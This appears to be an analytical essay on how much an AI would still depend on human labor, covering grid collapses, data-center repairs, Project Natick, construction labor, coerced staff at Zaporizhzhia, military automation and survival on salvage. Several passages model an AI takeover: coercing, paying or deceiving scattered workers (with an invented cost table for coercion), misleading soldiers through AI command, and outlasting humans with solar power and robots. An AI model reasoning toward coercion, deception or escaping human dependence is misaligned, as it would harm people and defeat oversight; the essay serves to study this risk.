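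Texas came close to such a collapse in February 2021. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how a winter storm raised demand for heating while the cold disabled power plants and their supporting equipment, so operators had to cut off customers to reduce demand. For more than four minutes, the frequency stayed below a level at which many remaining plants would have disconnected after nine minutes. Software could easily make the decision to cut off customers, and an AI that didn't need to please them could cut off whole cities.

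The whole grid in Spain and Portugal went down on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control, and generators in Spain that cut their output or disconnected. According to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, operators had responded to the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting lines in southern Spain, which raised the voltage. The grid then collapsed within 90 seconds, partly because it lacked automation. The control rooms were staffed, but people can't do much in 90 seconds, so software may be better at running a grid from moment to moment.

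Restarting a grid is much harder, because most power plants need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. Operators begin a "black start" with the few plants that can start themselves, often hydro plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. They connect a power line, then a little demand, then another plant, and gradually build an island of working grid. Once they have several islands, they match their frequencies and join them. During this process, a long line with little demand on it can push the voltage too high, and refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all switch on at once when power returns.

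By 15:30 on the day of the Iberian blackout, Spain had eight of these islands, according to Power Peak Digest. Some early black-start attempts had failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Operators fully restored the Portuguese transmission system by 00:22 and the Spanish one by 04:00, more than 15 hours after the collapse. They could reconnect to a working European grid and send crews to substations, which an AI without people might not be able to do. During a blackout, substation equipment runs on backup batteries that typically last from several hours to a day, after which someone may have to operate the switches by hand.

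Operators get little practice at this. According to Digital Substation, the final report calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to certain control and protection systems, and the investigators couldn't fully reconstruct the oscillations because the grid had too few sensors of the right kind. An AI could practice in simulation, but a simulation built from incomplete measurements would miss some of the faults. An AI would be safer if it avoided the large grid.

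### A data center with its own power plant

When the grid fails, a data center runs on batteries for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. The generators usually have a day or two of fuel on site, and after that someone has to deliver more.

Backup power equipment is itself a common cause of outages. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 data center owners and operators in spring 2026. The Uptime Institute advises the industry on reliability. Only 85 people answered the question about the cause of a recent damaging outage, and 56% of them blamed power. In a related Uptime survey, the most common causes of power-related outages were the uninterruptible power supply (39%), the switches that transfer the load to backup power (34%) and the generators (28%). Uptime doesn't count grid failures as a cause because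 it thinks a data center should be able to keep running through them.

*Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) reports that many of the largest AI data centers need so much electricity that developers place them near power plants. If such a site can also run disconnected from the grid, it can keep running when the grid collapses a thousand kilometers away. But its owner then has to run a small utility, with many of the kinds of equipment that cause the most outages. A gas-fired site still needs wells and pipelines that people maintain.

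Solar panels and batteries avoid the fuel problem, but they take up a lot of space. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their peak output, so a data center that uses 100 megawatts around the clock would need at least 400 megawatts of panels, covering roughly eight square kilometers. It would also need about 1,500 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 15-hour night. Cloudy weeks would take more. An AI with no customers could manage with a smaller system by slowing its chips at night or switching them off. It would think more slowly on average, but it might accept that to stop depending on a pipeline.

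An AI would also need only one such site to survive, which is the best argument that a collapse of the grid would not end AI. If everyone died and left behind one human-level AI on a chip, a solar panel and two robots under its control, the AI could run another copy of itself each time the robots salvaged another chip and panel. Most home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and some wiring. The AI would not need a working grid in this scenario, but its two robots would have to be very good and last long enough to build or repair others. No existing robot comes close to that.

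### What people do inside a data center

Building a large AI data center can employ thousands of people for many months, but a typical data center supports fewer than 200 local jobs once it is running, according to US Chamber of Commerce figures that Goldman and Rapp cite. These workers include technicians, facilities staff and security guards.

Some data center work can be done remotely. About 11% of job postings for data center technicians and engineers were remote in 2025, up from 6% in 2024, according to figures in IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers*. Michael Gale of the software company EnterpriseDB told IT Brew that data centers are already mostly automated under human supervision, and that AI will increasingly leave people to handle the unusual events.

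The unusual events often require physical work. Technicians re-seat or replace optical cables, swap dead power supplies and faulty servers, fix leaks in liquid cooling, replace pumps and filters, test batteries, and change the oil in generators. Each job is simple for a person, but robots have been poor at handling cables in tight spaces, and re-seating a cable means finding the right plug among hundreds and pushing it in without disturbing the ones around it. Robotic arms have fetched tape cartridges in storage libraries for decades, but engineers designed those cartridges and shelves for the arms. Operators don't publish the share of repairs that robots do, but it is probably close to zero.

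Much of the hands-on work serves a business purpose that an AI wouldn't share. Operators in the Uptime survey replaced their servers after about 41 months, largely to get better performance. A site with 100,000 servers on that schedule replaces about 80 a day. If it replaced only failed servers, and 4% failed each year, it would replace about 11 a day. An AI that kept servers until they failed would need far less labor than today's staffing suggests, and less still if it left the failed ones in the rack.

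Most operators also don't trust AI to control physical equipment. In the Uptime survey, 71% would let a well-trained AI analyze sensor data or prioritize alarms, and 65% would let it do predictive maintenance tasks. Only 31% would let it control settings such as cooling temperatures, and 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment. The share who wouldn't let AI make any of these decisions rose from 6% to 9% in a year. These answers measure operators' willingness to use AI more than what AI can do. Uptime expects the answers to change a lot as operators get experience with specialized tools.

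Meanwhile, 53% of operators in the same survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% in 2025, and 38% had a shortage of electrical skills. AI could help by simplifying some jobs so that operators can fill entry-level posts faster, but Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises the concern that staff will lose skills as AI takes over more decisions. If that happened, a data center could become hard to run without its AI well before the AI could run it alone, and staff would be less able to take over from an AI they no longer trusted.

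### Two years on the seabed

The best-documented test of computers running without repairs was Project Natick. In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed steel tube containing 864 servers 36 meters to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The tube held dry nitrogen, which corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and nobody opened it for two years.

Microsoft's underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land, according to its *Project Natick* page. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight failures out of 864 servers, while TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reports eight out of 855. Either way, just under 1% failed in two years, which implies about 7% on land. Luck could plausibly have halved or doubled a count as small as eight, but the advantage over land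 is too large to dismiss.

Microsoft's team suspected the servers did better because of the nitrogen and because nobody was there to bump into them. So some repairs in ordinary data centers may fix damage that people caused. Similarly, in the Uptime survey, 89% of operators who had suffered a damaging outage thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

Natick still depended on people during its two years underwater. People ran the Orkney grid that powered it, and a Microsoft team monitored it from land. Sinking it and raising it each took marine specialists, a barge with winches and a full day of unusually calm sea. For sealed data centers, Microsoft planned to leave failed servers switched off and replace everything about once every five years. That moves the human labor from the server room to shipyards and server factories.

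The servers were also ordinary ones, which run cooler than AI accelerators. Accelerators may well fail at about the 10% a year assumed earlier, which would leave a sealed hall with 59% of them working after five years. That is enough to keep an AI running if software can route work around the dead chips. Failures in equipment that many chips share are a more serious risk, since one failed pump or leaking pipe could stop a whole row of accelerators.

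Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, said, "My team worked on it, and it worked," but added that she wasn't building subsea data centers anywhere (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*). A company may still prefer to send in technicians after finding that it can run a data center without repairs.

### Repairs spread over a continent

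The power lines, fiber cables, roads and mines that serve data centers are far more scattered than the equipment inside them. This infrastructure is the main reason Lee thinks an AI would need far more people than the thousands Cotra suggested. A company can more easily study and automate jobs at a chip plant, where the workers are in one place, than repairs to power lines that could break anywhere in a forest.

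Lee had made a similar point in 2023 in his newsletter, Understanding AI, writing that few if any robots could repair overhead lines or buried fiber, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Of these tasks, driving has changed most since then. Lee said in a joint interview with Cotra that the robotaxi company Waymo now basically has working self-driving technology, although it will need years to reach most places. He had seen a similar delay at Starship, whose small sidewalk robots deliver lunches. Six years after he first thought the robots were about to appear everywhere, the company was much bigger but they still weren't everywhere. He suspected that reliability, repair labor and thin profits had held them back.

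Mining is more automated than Lee's example of a mine in Chile suggests. The Gabriela Mistral copper mine there has used driverless haul trucks since it opened in 2008. People still maintain the trucks, so Lee's point about the last 1% of the work still holds. But the example also shows that remote sites can be good places to automate, because they have few bystanders and companies have to pay people extra to live there.

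A region might need far fewer general-purpose robots than the human repairers they replace, as a rough calculation shows. In a region 1,000 kilometers on each side where a repair crew must reach every fault within three hours, each base can cover a radius of about 130 kilometers at road speeds, so the region needs about 25 bases. Human repairers specialize, so if the equipment calls for 20 trades, from high-voltage work to splicing fiber, the region needs 500 crews, one for each trade at each base, even if most are idle on a typical day. A robot could load the software for whichever trade it needed, so 25 robot crews could cover the distances, with more added where the amount of work required it.

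The three-hour limit matters just as much. If every site had enough stored energy, spare parts and alternative routes to wait a day for repairs, one central base could reach them all. Companies seldom build in that much slack because customers won't wait, but an AI could do so. Lee is therefore probably right about how many people today's infrastructure needs, though a smaller system that can tolerate longer repair delays could need far fewer.

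The calculation assumes that the right part is in stock. The largest grid transformers weigh hundreds of tons, utilities usually order them to a particular design, and delivery often takes two years or more. A robot crew that reached a burned-out transformer in three hours would have nothing to install without a spare. The factories that make such parts would also have to run without people, or the AI would have to stockpile spares before it lost the people who make them.

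Some of Lee's readers wanted computers to keep depending on people for repairs. One suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain the machines. Another preferred to allow repair robots but require a person on site to control them, with up to ten robots per operator. Ten million robots working around the clock would then need at least a million operators on duty at all times. The first reader replied that this rule would be hard to enforce worldwide, because it is easier to see whether a robot has human-level hands than whether it takes orders over the internet. Either rule would also have a large economic cost.

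### Building takes more people than running

The shortage of workers is worst in construction. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data center capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled trade labor, while a megawatt of new power generation takes another 6 and a megawatt of transmission 0.05. The data center work includes about 1,800 hours for electricians, more than in older data centers because AI equipment needs denser and more precise wiring.

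By these figures, a one-gigawatt data center and the power plant to supply it take about 11,000 person-years to build. If 500 people then ran and repaired both, construction would use as much labor as 22 years of operation.

Even an AI that didn't want to grow would eventually need builders to replace worn-out infrastructure. If everything lasted 30 years, replacing a thirtieth of it each year would take about 370 person-years of labor per gigawatt, nearly as much as running it. Doubling capacity in a year would take 11,000 person-years of construction labor per existing gigawatt, or 22 times the operating staff. Robots that could only run and repair existing infrastructure would therefore let an AI survive for some decades, but they wouldn't meet Cotra's test, which requires growth.

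Builders are scarce now, at least in the United States. CSIS estimates that the AI boom will require about 63,000 extra skilled workers by 2030 even if investment soon fades, and about 140,000 if AI transforms the economy as electricity did. Apprenticeships take four to five years, and many experienced workers are near retirement. Instructors are also scarce, because an electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field but often only $50,000 to $70,000 teaching. CSIS calls its model a sensitivity test, so the estimates are better evidence that a shortage is likely than of its exact size.

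Electricians and pipefitters therefore have considerable bargaining power over how fast AI expands. As in chipmaking, delay costs far more than wages, and CSIS notes that an idle site can tie up hundreds of millions of dollars. If these workers refused to work, AI would stop growing almost at once, though existing data centers would keep running until something broke that their own staff couldn't fix. The builders' bargaining power would also weaken once an AI had all the computing it wanted.

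The dependence on human labor could also outlast a single building boom. Goldman and Rapp note that developers now plan huge sites in phases over decades, and that older data centers need refitting for AI. Companies may try to save labor by assembling more of each site in factories, where simpler robots can do more of the work, but people still have to lay the foundations and connect the pieces.

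### Judging how close this is

The most direct measure of dependence on human labor is the number of repairs per megawatt per year that need a person on site, counted across the data center, its power plant and the lines between them. A second measure, best reported with the first, is the longest time the same system has run at full load with nobody entering. Operators already log repairs and visits for their own use, so they could produce both figures without new equipment.

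| Measure | Reading in late 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs per megawatt that need a person | Operators don't normally publish it | Falls if operators abandon broken machines or leave out contractors |
| Longest unattended run | Two years for Natick's servers; no comparable test of a data center with its own power plant | The site may rely on a grid that people run |
| Time to restart a grid without field crews | No example; Spain took over 15 hours with crews and a working neighbor | Simulations leave out stuck switches and flat batteries |
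| Skilled labor to build one megawatt | About 11 person-years including generation, going by CSIS | Factory assembly moves the labor elsewhere |
| Share of line and cable repairs that machines do | Probably close to zero | Drone inspections can pass for repairs |

A low on-site headcount can be misleading, because a data center may still depend on people elsewhere. One with 20 employees may rely on a maintenance contractor, a regional utility and a diesel supplier, whose workers are not on its payroll. A "lights-out" data center, like a lights-out fab, may have off-site staff who drive over when a part fails.

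Headcounts can also overstate how much AI depends on people. Nuclear plants keep licensed operators on duty because the law requires it, whether or not software could do their jobs, and most data centers employ guards to protect them from other people. Hydro plants run with far fewer staff when their owners are comfortable with remote control. If regulators and insurers became equally comfortable with AI running gas plants and data centers, the number of people on duty could drop within a few years without any advance in robots, leaving few workers besides the repair crews.

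## Armed force and obedience without human consent

Those repair crews would have a lot of power, because people who can keep a data center running can also refuse to. Their refusal could stop mattering in two ways. Machines might become able to do the work, so the AI would lose little if the crews refused. Or the AI might get the work done anyway, by forcing the crews, paying other people or deceiving everyone about what the work is for. The second way requires no new robots, so it could become possible years before machines can replace the crews.

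### Willing, paid and frightened helpers

Arithmetic supports Cotra's view that a few coerced or willing helpers could be enough once an AI needs only thousands of people. An AI that needed 30 million workers would have to persuade or control about one in 270 people worldwide. If it needed 5,000, and anyone fit for manual work would do, it would need one in 1.6 million. But if the 5,000 had to come from 50,000 specialists in chip machinery and power grids, it would need one in ten of them.

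Heninger and Lee object that the people an AI needs are many and scattered. Loggers and the technicians who climb telephone poles, for example, could not all live in one area. It takes more guards to control scattered workers than workers in one camp, and one person's refusal could stop production far away.

Spare helpers would solve part of this problem. Suppose an AI relies on 100 sites, each with one helper who has a 1% chance of refusing in a given month. The chance that every site keeps working that month is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With two helpers at each site, either of whom can do the job, it rises to 99%. This assumes that people refuse independently, but strikers refuse together. However, scattered workers who have never met would find it harder to organize a strike.

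Human helpers would be easier to replace if an AI directed their work, because they would supply only hands and eyes while the AI made the judgments. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with working this way. Workers who refused would take no essential knowledge with them. The cameras workers wore would also show the AI when someone was doing a job badly on purpose.

Deception becomes easier too, because no worker needs to see the whole plan. A technician who replaces a circuit breaker may not know what it powers. An AI with money could hire technicians through ordinary contractors, and many delivery drivers already take their instructions from an app without meeting a manager. People who accept payment do consent, unlike people who are forced, but their work lets the AI carry on even if everyone else refuses.

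Whether coercion would suit an AI better than wages depends on what it costs. The invented figures below show output and costs per worker.

| Arrangement | Output | Wages or upkeep | Guards | Left for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, paid workers | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Coerced workers, human guards | 70 | 20 | 16 | 34 |
| Coerced workers, human guards, AI directs each step | 85 | 20 | 16 | 49 |
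| Coerced workers, robot guards | 70 | 20 | 2 | 48 |

Paying people is the better choice in the first comparison, because frightened workers produce less and guards cost money. Coercion becomes the better choice if AI direction recovers some of the lost output or if robots replace the guards. The figures assume that human guards will obey orders, and they leave out the chance that coercion would provoke an uprising, which could easily outweigh a gain of eight or nine units per worker.

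### Coerced workers at a nuclear plant

Russian forces seized Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power station, in March 2022 and still hold it. Many of the Ukrainian staff kept working there under Russian command, which is rare evidence of what skilled people will do under duress.

Most accounts of the coercion come from the Ukrainian side. According to Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026), Ukraine's nuclear company Energoatom says that employees faced pressure, sometimes physical, to sign contracts with its Russian counterpart, Rosatom. At least one was beaten to death in a police station after refusing to cooperate. The Ukrainian organization Truth Hounds counts at least 78 employees whom the occupiers detained and abused. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has had inspectors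 at the site since September 2022, but the IAEA (2025) reported that security personnel sometimes prevented staff from speaking openly to the inspectors.

Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant generated electricity for about six months under Russian occupation. Operators shut down the last operating reactor on 11 September 2022, after fighting had repeatedly cut the power lines, and no reactor there has supplied the grid since. Shut reactors still need people to run pumps, watch instruments and look after spent fuel. After two years at the site, the IAEA (2024) had recorded no damage to the nuclear fuel and no radioactive release above regulatory limits. In summer 2025, the emergency diesel generators still started on time in tests.

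Other work suffered more. MIA, North Macedonia's news agency, reported IAEA findings from 2022 that the plant's fire brigade had 80 members instead of the usual 150. By spring 2024 the training center had 119 of its original 260 instructors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NucNet's *Staffing situation could affect safety, says IAEA head* quotes a warning that the shortage of maintenance staff was not sustainable. In summer 2025 inspectors still found that maintenance fell short of what they would expect in normal operation, and a slow search for spare parts had delayed the yearly servicing of the diesel generators. Coerced staff could apparently monitor the machines for years, but repairs and training declined.

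The number of qualified people remaining is disputed. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in April 2026 that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown", the state in which the reactors are cool and unpressurized. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian industry group challenges Grossi's assessment of staffing crisis* reports that the Ukrainian Nuclear Society rejected this in a letter that July. The society said that the number of licensed employees who could make decisions about the reactors had fallen from 159 to 22, and that only about 3,000 of nearly 11,000 former employees still had access.

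Both sides' numbers could be right. Inspectors have seen at least three authorized people in each of the six control rooms, or 18 at a time. Three shifts a day would take 54 people even with no days off, so most of them can't be among the 22. Russian-authorized operators presumably fill the other places. The society complains that nobody outside knows how many of these operators there are or how well qualified they are, and the IAEA agrees that it can't fully assess the staff without open conversations. Plant managers told the IAEA in 2024 that they had about 5,000 staff and 800 vacancies, used more contractors than before, and followed Rosatom's norms, which call for fewer people than Ukraine's.

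The plant has generated no power since 2022, but this is weak evidence that coerced labor can't run it. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 removed its main source of cooling water, and the IAEA understands that no reactor will restart while the war threatens the site. Russia has licensed two of the reactors for ten years and wants licenses for all six by January 2028, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ZNPP power restoration continues* (2026), so its officials seem to think they can staff them. The war also drives workers away, and the plant has trouble recruiting so close to the front. In July 2026, World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) reported an attack on the plant's management.

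Coercion alone was not enough either. Russia already had a nuclear industry that could send operators, contractors, spare parts and inspectors. An AI without such allies would need the expertise itself and would have to direct less skilled people through the work. Nuclear safety rules require staff to make decisions "free of undue pressure", partly because stress leads to mistakes. If an AI made the decisions, frightened workers could do less harm through poor judgment, but they could still turn the wrong valve.

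Zaporizhzhia also supports Heninger and Lee's point about geography. Russian troops control the plant but not everything it depends on. The main power line has been out of service since 24 March 2026. The damaged cables are above the Dnipro River, so the IAEA (2026) had to negotiate a local ceasefire before anyone could repair them. Ta Nea's *Ζαπορίζια* (2026) describes the plant running its cooling on diesel generators after strikes cut it off from the grid. A year earlier, managers had estimated that the plant had enough generator fuel on site for about 20 days. If resistance to an AI were as widespread, the AI would have this problem at thousands of sites.

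Russian National Guard troops with armored vehicles guard the plant. The coercion therefore still depends on consent, but from the soldiers instead of the operators.

### Five jobs that soldiers do

An AI could coerce people without any soldiers' consent only if machines could do everything an army needs people for. These jobs include choosing and attacking targets, command, supply and repair, making arms, and holding territory. Progress on them has been very uneven.

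Weapons that attack without a person approving each target are decades old. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and Israel's Harpy drone can search an area for radar transmitters and attack them. Missiles and radars are easy for a machine to recognize, unlike a fighter among civilians. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack without a radio link after an operator has picked the target. Pentagon policy, set in 2012 and updated in 2023, allows autonomous weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on such weapons. How much autonomy to allow is therefore partly a political choice, and a government could change its policy much faster than it could build a new kind of army.

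In military command, software already combines sensor data and suggests targets, and people approve the decisions. NATO bought one such system, Maven, from the US company Palantir in 2025. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. Their statement did not set up any way to verify compliance.

Supply and repair depend much more on people. Ground robots carry ammunition and evacuate wounded soldiers in Ukraine, but people load, steer and repair them. The word "uncrewed" can be misleading, because keeping a patrol of the US Air Force's Reaper drones in the air takes well over a hundred people, including pilots on the ground, mechanics and analysts.

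Arms factories use the same kinds of machines, materials and workers as other factories, so they will probably need people for about as long. Binder argues that once industry is fully automated, a state could build an arsenal without defense workers, and a state with few citizens could field far more firepower than a populous rival. Stored weapons could matter earlier, because an AI that seized them could fight for a while without making more.

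Holding territory is probably furthest from automation. Soldiers who occupy a town search buildings, guard pipes and power lines, and deal with people who neither fight nor obey. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an attack near Kharkiv that used only remote-controlled ground vehicles and drones. People still steered those machines, and taking a trench this way is much easier than governing a city. An AI that controlled wages, food deliveries or electricity might need fewer patrols, but only if it could protect those systems.

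| Job | Part that machines do | Part that people do | How progress can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and attacking targets | Act alone against missiles, radars and other distinctive targets | Choose where and when to use the weapon | Trials may use open ground and obvious targets |
| Command | Combine data, suggest targets and plans | Approve decisions, bear responsibility | Approval can become a formality long before the rules change |
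| Supply and repair | Carry some loads over short distances | Load, steer, refuel, mend | A vehicle with no driver may have a large crew elsewhere |
| Arms production | Do many separate factory steps | Assemble, maintain, supply materials | Existing stocks hide a failure to make more |
| Holding territory | Watch from the air, attack intruders | Search, guard, repair, govern | Denying ground to an enemy differs from controlling it |

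The number of autonomous weapons is a poor measure of a military's independence from humans. A better test would be an exercise in which a force held ground for a month with no humans operating, supplying or repairing it.

### Who gives orders and who carries them out

A military can automate command and combat separately. AI could decide what units do while soldiers still drive the trucks and fire the guns, or machines could do the fighting while a president or general still decides whom they fight. Automating command removes the people who could refuse to give an order, and automating combat removes those who could refuse to carry it out.

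| | Soldiers carry out the orders | Machines carry out the orders |
|---|---|---|
| People give the orders | Officers and soldiers can both refuse | A few leaders can use force without soldiers' agreement |
| AI gives the orders | Soldiers can refuse, if they know enough to see why they should | Nobody in the chain can refuse |

Refusals have mattered in past crises. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup, which soon collapsed. Petrov could assess the warning himself, and the KGB unit knew whom it would be attacking. Soldiers who take instructions from an AI might see only the information it chose to show them.

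Governments will probably hand over command to AI well before they have armies that need no people. Planning software can spread across an existing force in months, while robots that replace mechanics and infantry have to be invented, built and maintained. Rivalry between governments adds pressure to hand over command. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the careful integration of AI into command "increasingly essential" to military strength. It also calls keeping meaningful human control over such systems a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clear rules for deciding when it is solved.

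A misaligned AI could gain a lot from commanding a military of human soldiers. The soldiers would still have to obey, but they would be used to following orders that came through the AI system, and deceiving them would be far easier than building an army. This control would last only until enough soldiers worked out what was happening. Machines under human command also carry a risk, because leaders might believe they controlled weapons whose software had other goals.

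### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments depend on people for more than the army, and this dependence gives citizens influence even where they can't vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence without any AI planning a takeover. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. In the United States, consumers account for roughly 70% of total spending, and about 60% of income goes to workers. If AI did the work and made more of the spending decisions, both kinds of influence would weaken.

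Each loss could also make the others worse. Companies that profited from replacing workers would have more money to lobby against laws that protect jobs, and governments that relied on AI profits would have less reason to resist that lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but have little say over where the economy goes, and a harsher one in which they can't afford basic needs. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

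Their account of states rests on governments' need for citizens' work, taxes and military service. The need for skilled workers gave rulers a reason to pay for schools, and the need for willing soldiers gave them a reason to extend political rights. They also credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations. Police and soldiers also limit a government because it has to avoid mistreating them or their communities too badly, and because they may refuse an order. Automated security forces would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance might let officials break up protests before they grew.

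The history of military service gives this argument only partial support. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and Americans did not lose their votes as a result. Laws, courts and habits can evidently protect political rights after the original reason for granting them has faded. But a volunteer army still consists of citizens who can refuse orders, so the end of the draft doesn't show what would happen if machines replaced them.

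Oil-funded states are a closer test of what happens when governments stop needing taxpayers. Binder writes that rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their people and often do, and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Kulveit and colleagues use the same states, which political scientists call rentier states, to illustrate their argument but don't test it on them.

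The wider research on oil and democracy is divided. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over periods going back as far as 1800 and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Some of the pattern Ross found may therefore come from other differences between oil states and the rest. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so institutions that are already strong may survive a change in where the government's money comes from.

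Oil states also show that people can be prosperous without political influence. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and secure public jobs but little say in government. Foreign workers do much of the labor there and have far fewer rights. The economy depends heavily on them, but this has not protected them well, probably because employers can easily replace any one of them. People in AI-directed jobs would be vulnerable for the same reason.

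Rulers share oil money partly to keep the loyalty of elites and the armed forces, because they still need people to guard the palace and the pipelines. An automated state would need neither taxpayers nor guards, which is not true of any existing oil state. Most rulers also care about at least some of their compatriots, while a misaligned AI might care about nobody. For both reasons, the generosity of the Gulf states is weak evidence that people would do well under a self-sufficient AI.

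### From mastery of production to military mastery

Cotra makes the strongest claim linking the industrial and military milestones. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that once AIs ran AI production better without people than with them, they would be supreme at physical tasks, including "blowing something up." By then, she writes, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and taking over the world "would be trivial for AI systems" if they wanted to.

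Her step from production to fighting ability is plausible, since an AI that could mine, build, repair and invent better alone than with human help could probably make and use weapons better too. But a stronger side can still lose if it starts at a large enough disadvantage, just as a chess program that beats any person in an even game can lose if it starts without its queen. People hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, which would stay just as powerful if machines became better at making new weapons.

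To win safely, an AI would have to stop people from using nuclear warheads. If a state launched 1,000 of them and the AI's defenses intercepted 99%, ten would get through. Those ten could cripple an AI that relied on a few advanced chip plants, but they might not stop one that had spread chip plants, power and data centers over 500 sites. Deterrence would also work differently, because a government that might lose ten cities is deterred partly by the deaths, while a misaligned AI would count only the loss of things that served its goals, including any human workers it still needed.

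AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence before it mastered production. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible ways, including finding submarines and mobile launchers, intercepting missiles, and confusing an enemy about what is happening. They don't estimate how likely any of these is. They distinguish dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly" that overturns it. Cotra's claim that takeover would be trivial holds only if an AI achieves a strategic monopoly, or persuades or deceives the people who control the warheads.

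Rival states are another obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state that bids for dominance through AI to face sabotage by others, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, because its success or its loss of control over the AI would threaten them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and recommend building AI infrastructure far from cities, which would make a strike less deadly and the threat of one more believable. But preventive attacks on dangerous rivals have often been proposed but not carried out. As they recount, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear arsenals.

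Rivalry would also protect people less if the same AI, or AIs willing to cooperate, served several governments at once. States might then keep watching one another while their AI advisers worked toward a common goal. The danger is greater if every country has an automated military, as Cotra assumes, but that assumption is a forecast about what governments will choose. Competition could push them that way, since a country that kept human soldiers would fall behind in conventional strength. But it could keep people in charge of its nuclear warning systems, communications and launch crews, which would weaken it much less than keeping a human army. Those crews could deter an AI only if they could learn of an attack without relying on that AI.

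## Could an AI act before it can run an industrial economy?

An AI with capable robots, its own chip plants, secure power and an army of machines could manage without people, but it might not need all of these before acting against them. People would leave behind a huge stock of chips, solar panels, vehicles and tools. If the AI could keep running on this stock for a few decades, it might have time to build the industry it lacked.

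### Living on salvage

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that almost as soon as AI can do everything people can, it will be able to survive indefinitely without them, after very little preparation. He defended this view in a long online discussion, the source of the scenario in which one AI with a solar panel and two robots outlives everyone. The argument has four steps.

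1. The AI gets its power from the panel, not the grid. Manufacturers design rooftop panels to last 25 to 30 years, and many would probably work for longer.
2. The robots salvage more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI. Ordinary houses contain good graphics chips, and data centers contain far more. Byrnes mentions reports of such chips lasting for decades, and an AI that couldn't replace them would keep them clean and cool.
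3. The robots repair one another and build more robots from salvage, such as car parts. The first ones would be clumsy, but students have built fingerless, remotely operated robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.
4. With many copies of itself and plenty of time, the AI works its way back to making its own chips.

Byrnes thinks the AI's chip industry could be much simpler than today's, which companies have optimized for cost. It could use electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits directly with a beam of electrons. He says these machines can draw finer lines than ASML's and are far easier to build, but they are so slow that matching a modern plant could take millions of them in warehouses covering square kilometers. No company would pay for that, but an AI might, or it might settle for making far fewer chips. It would still need pure silicon, etching gases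 and the other inputs unrelated to lithography.

One critic replied that the robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern supply chains, partly because the power stations would fail. When Byrnes pointed out that his AI never used the grid, the critic agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. The critic had earlier guessed that AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and people have already used up the most accessible resources.

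Solar panels and chips would last longer than weeks or months, but some batteries and today's robots may not. Ordinary car batteries go flat if nobody charges them and can be ruined within months. Electric cars are a better source of stored power, since a typical one's battery holds about eight times the 7.5 kilowatt-hours that a half-kilowatt chip uses over a 15-hour night. Robots are the weakest point, because hard use has broken dexterous hands within days.

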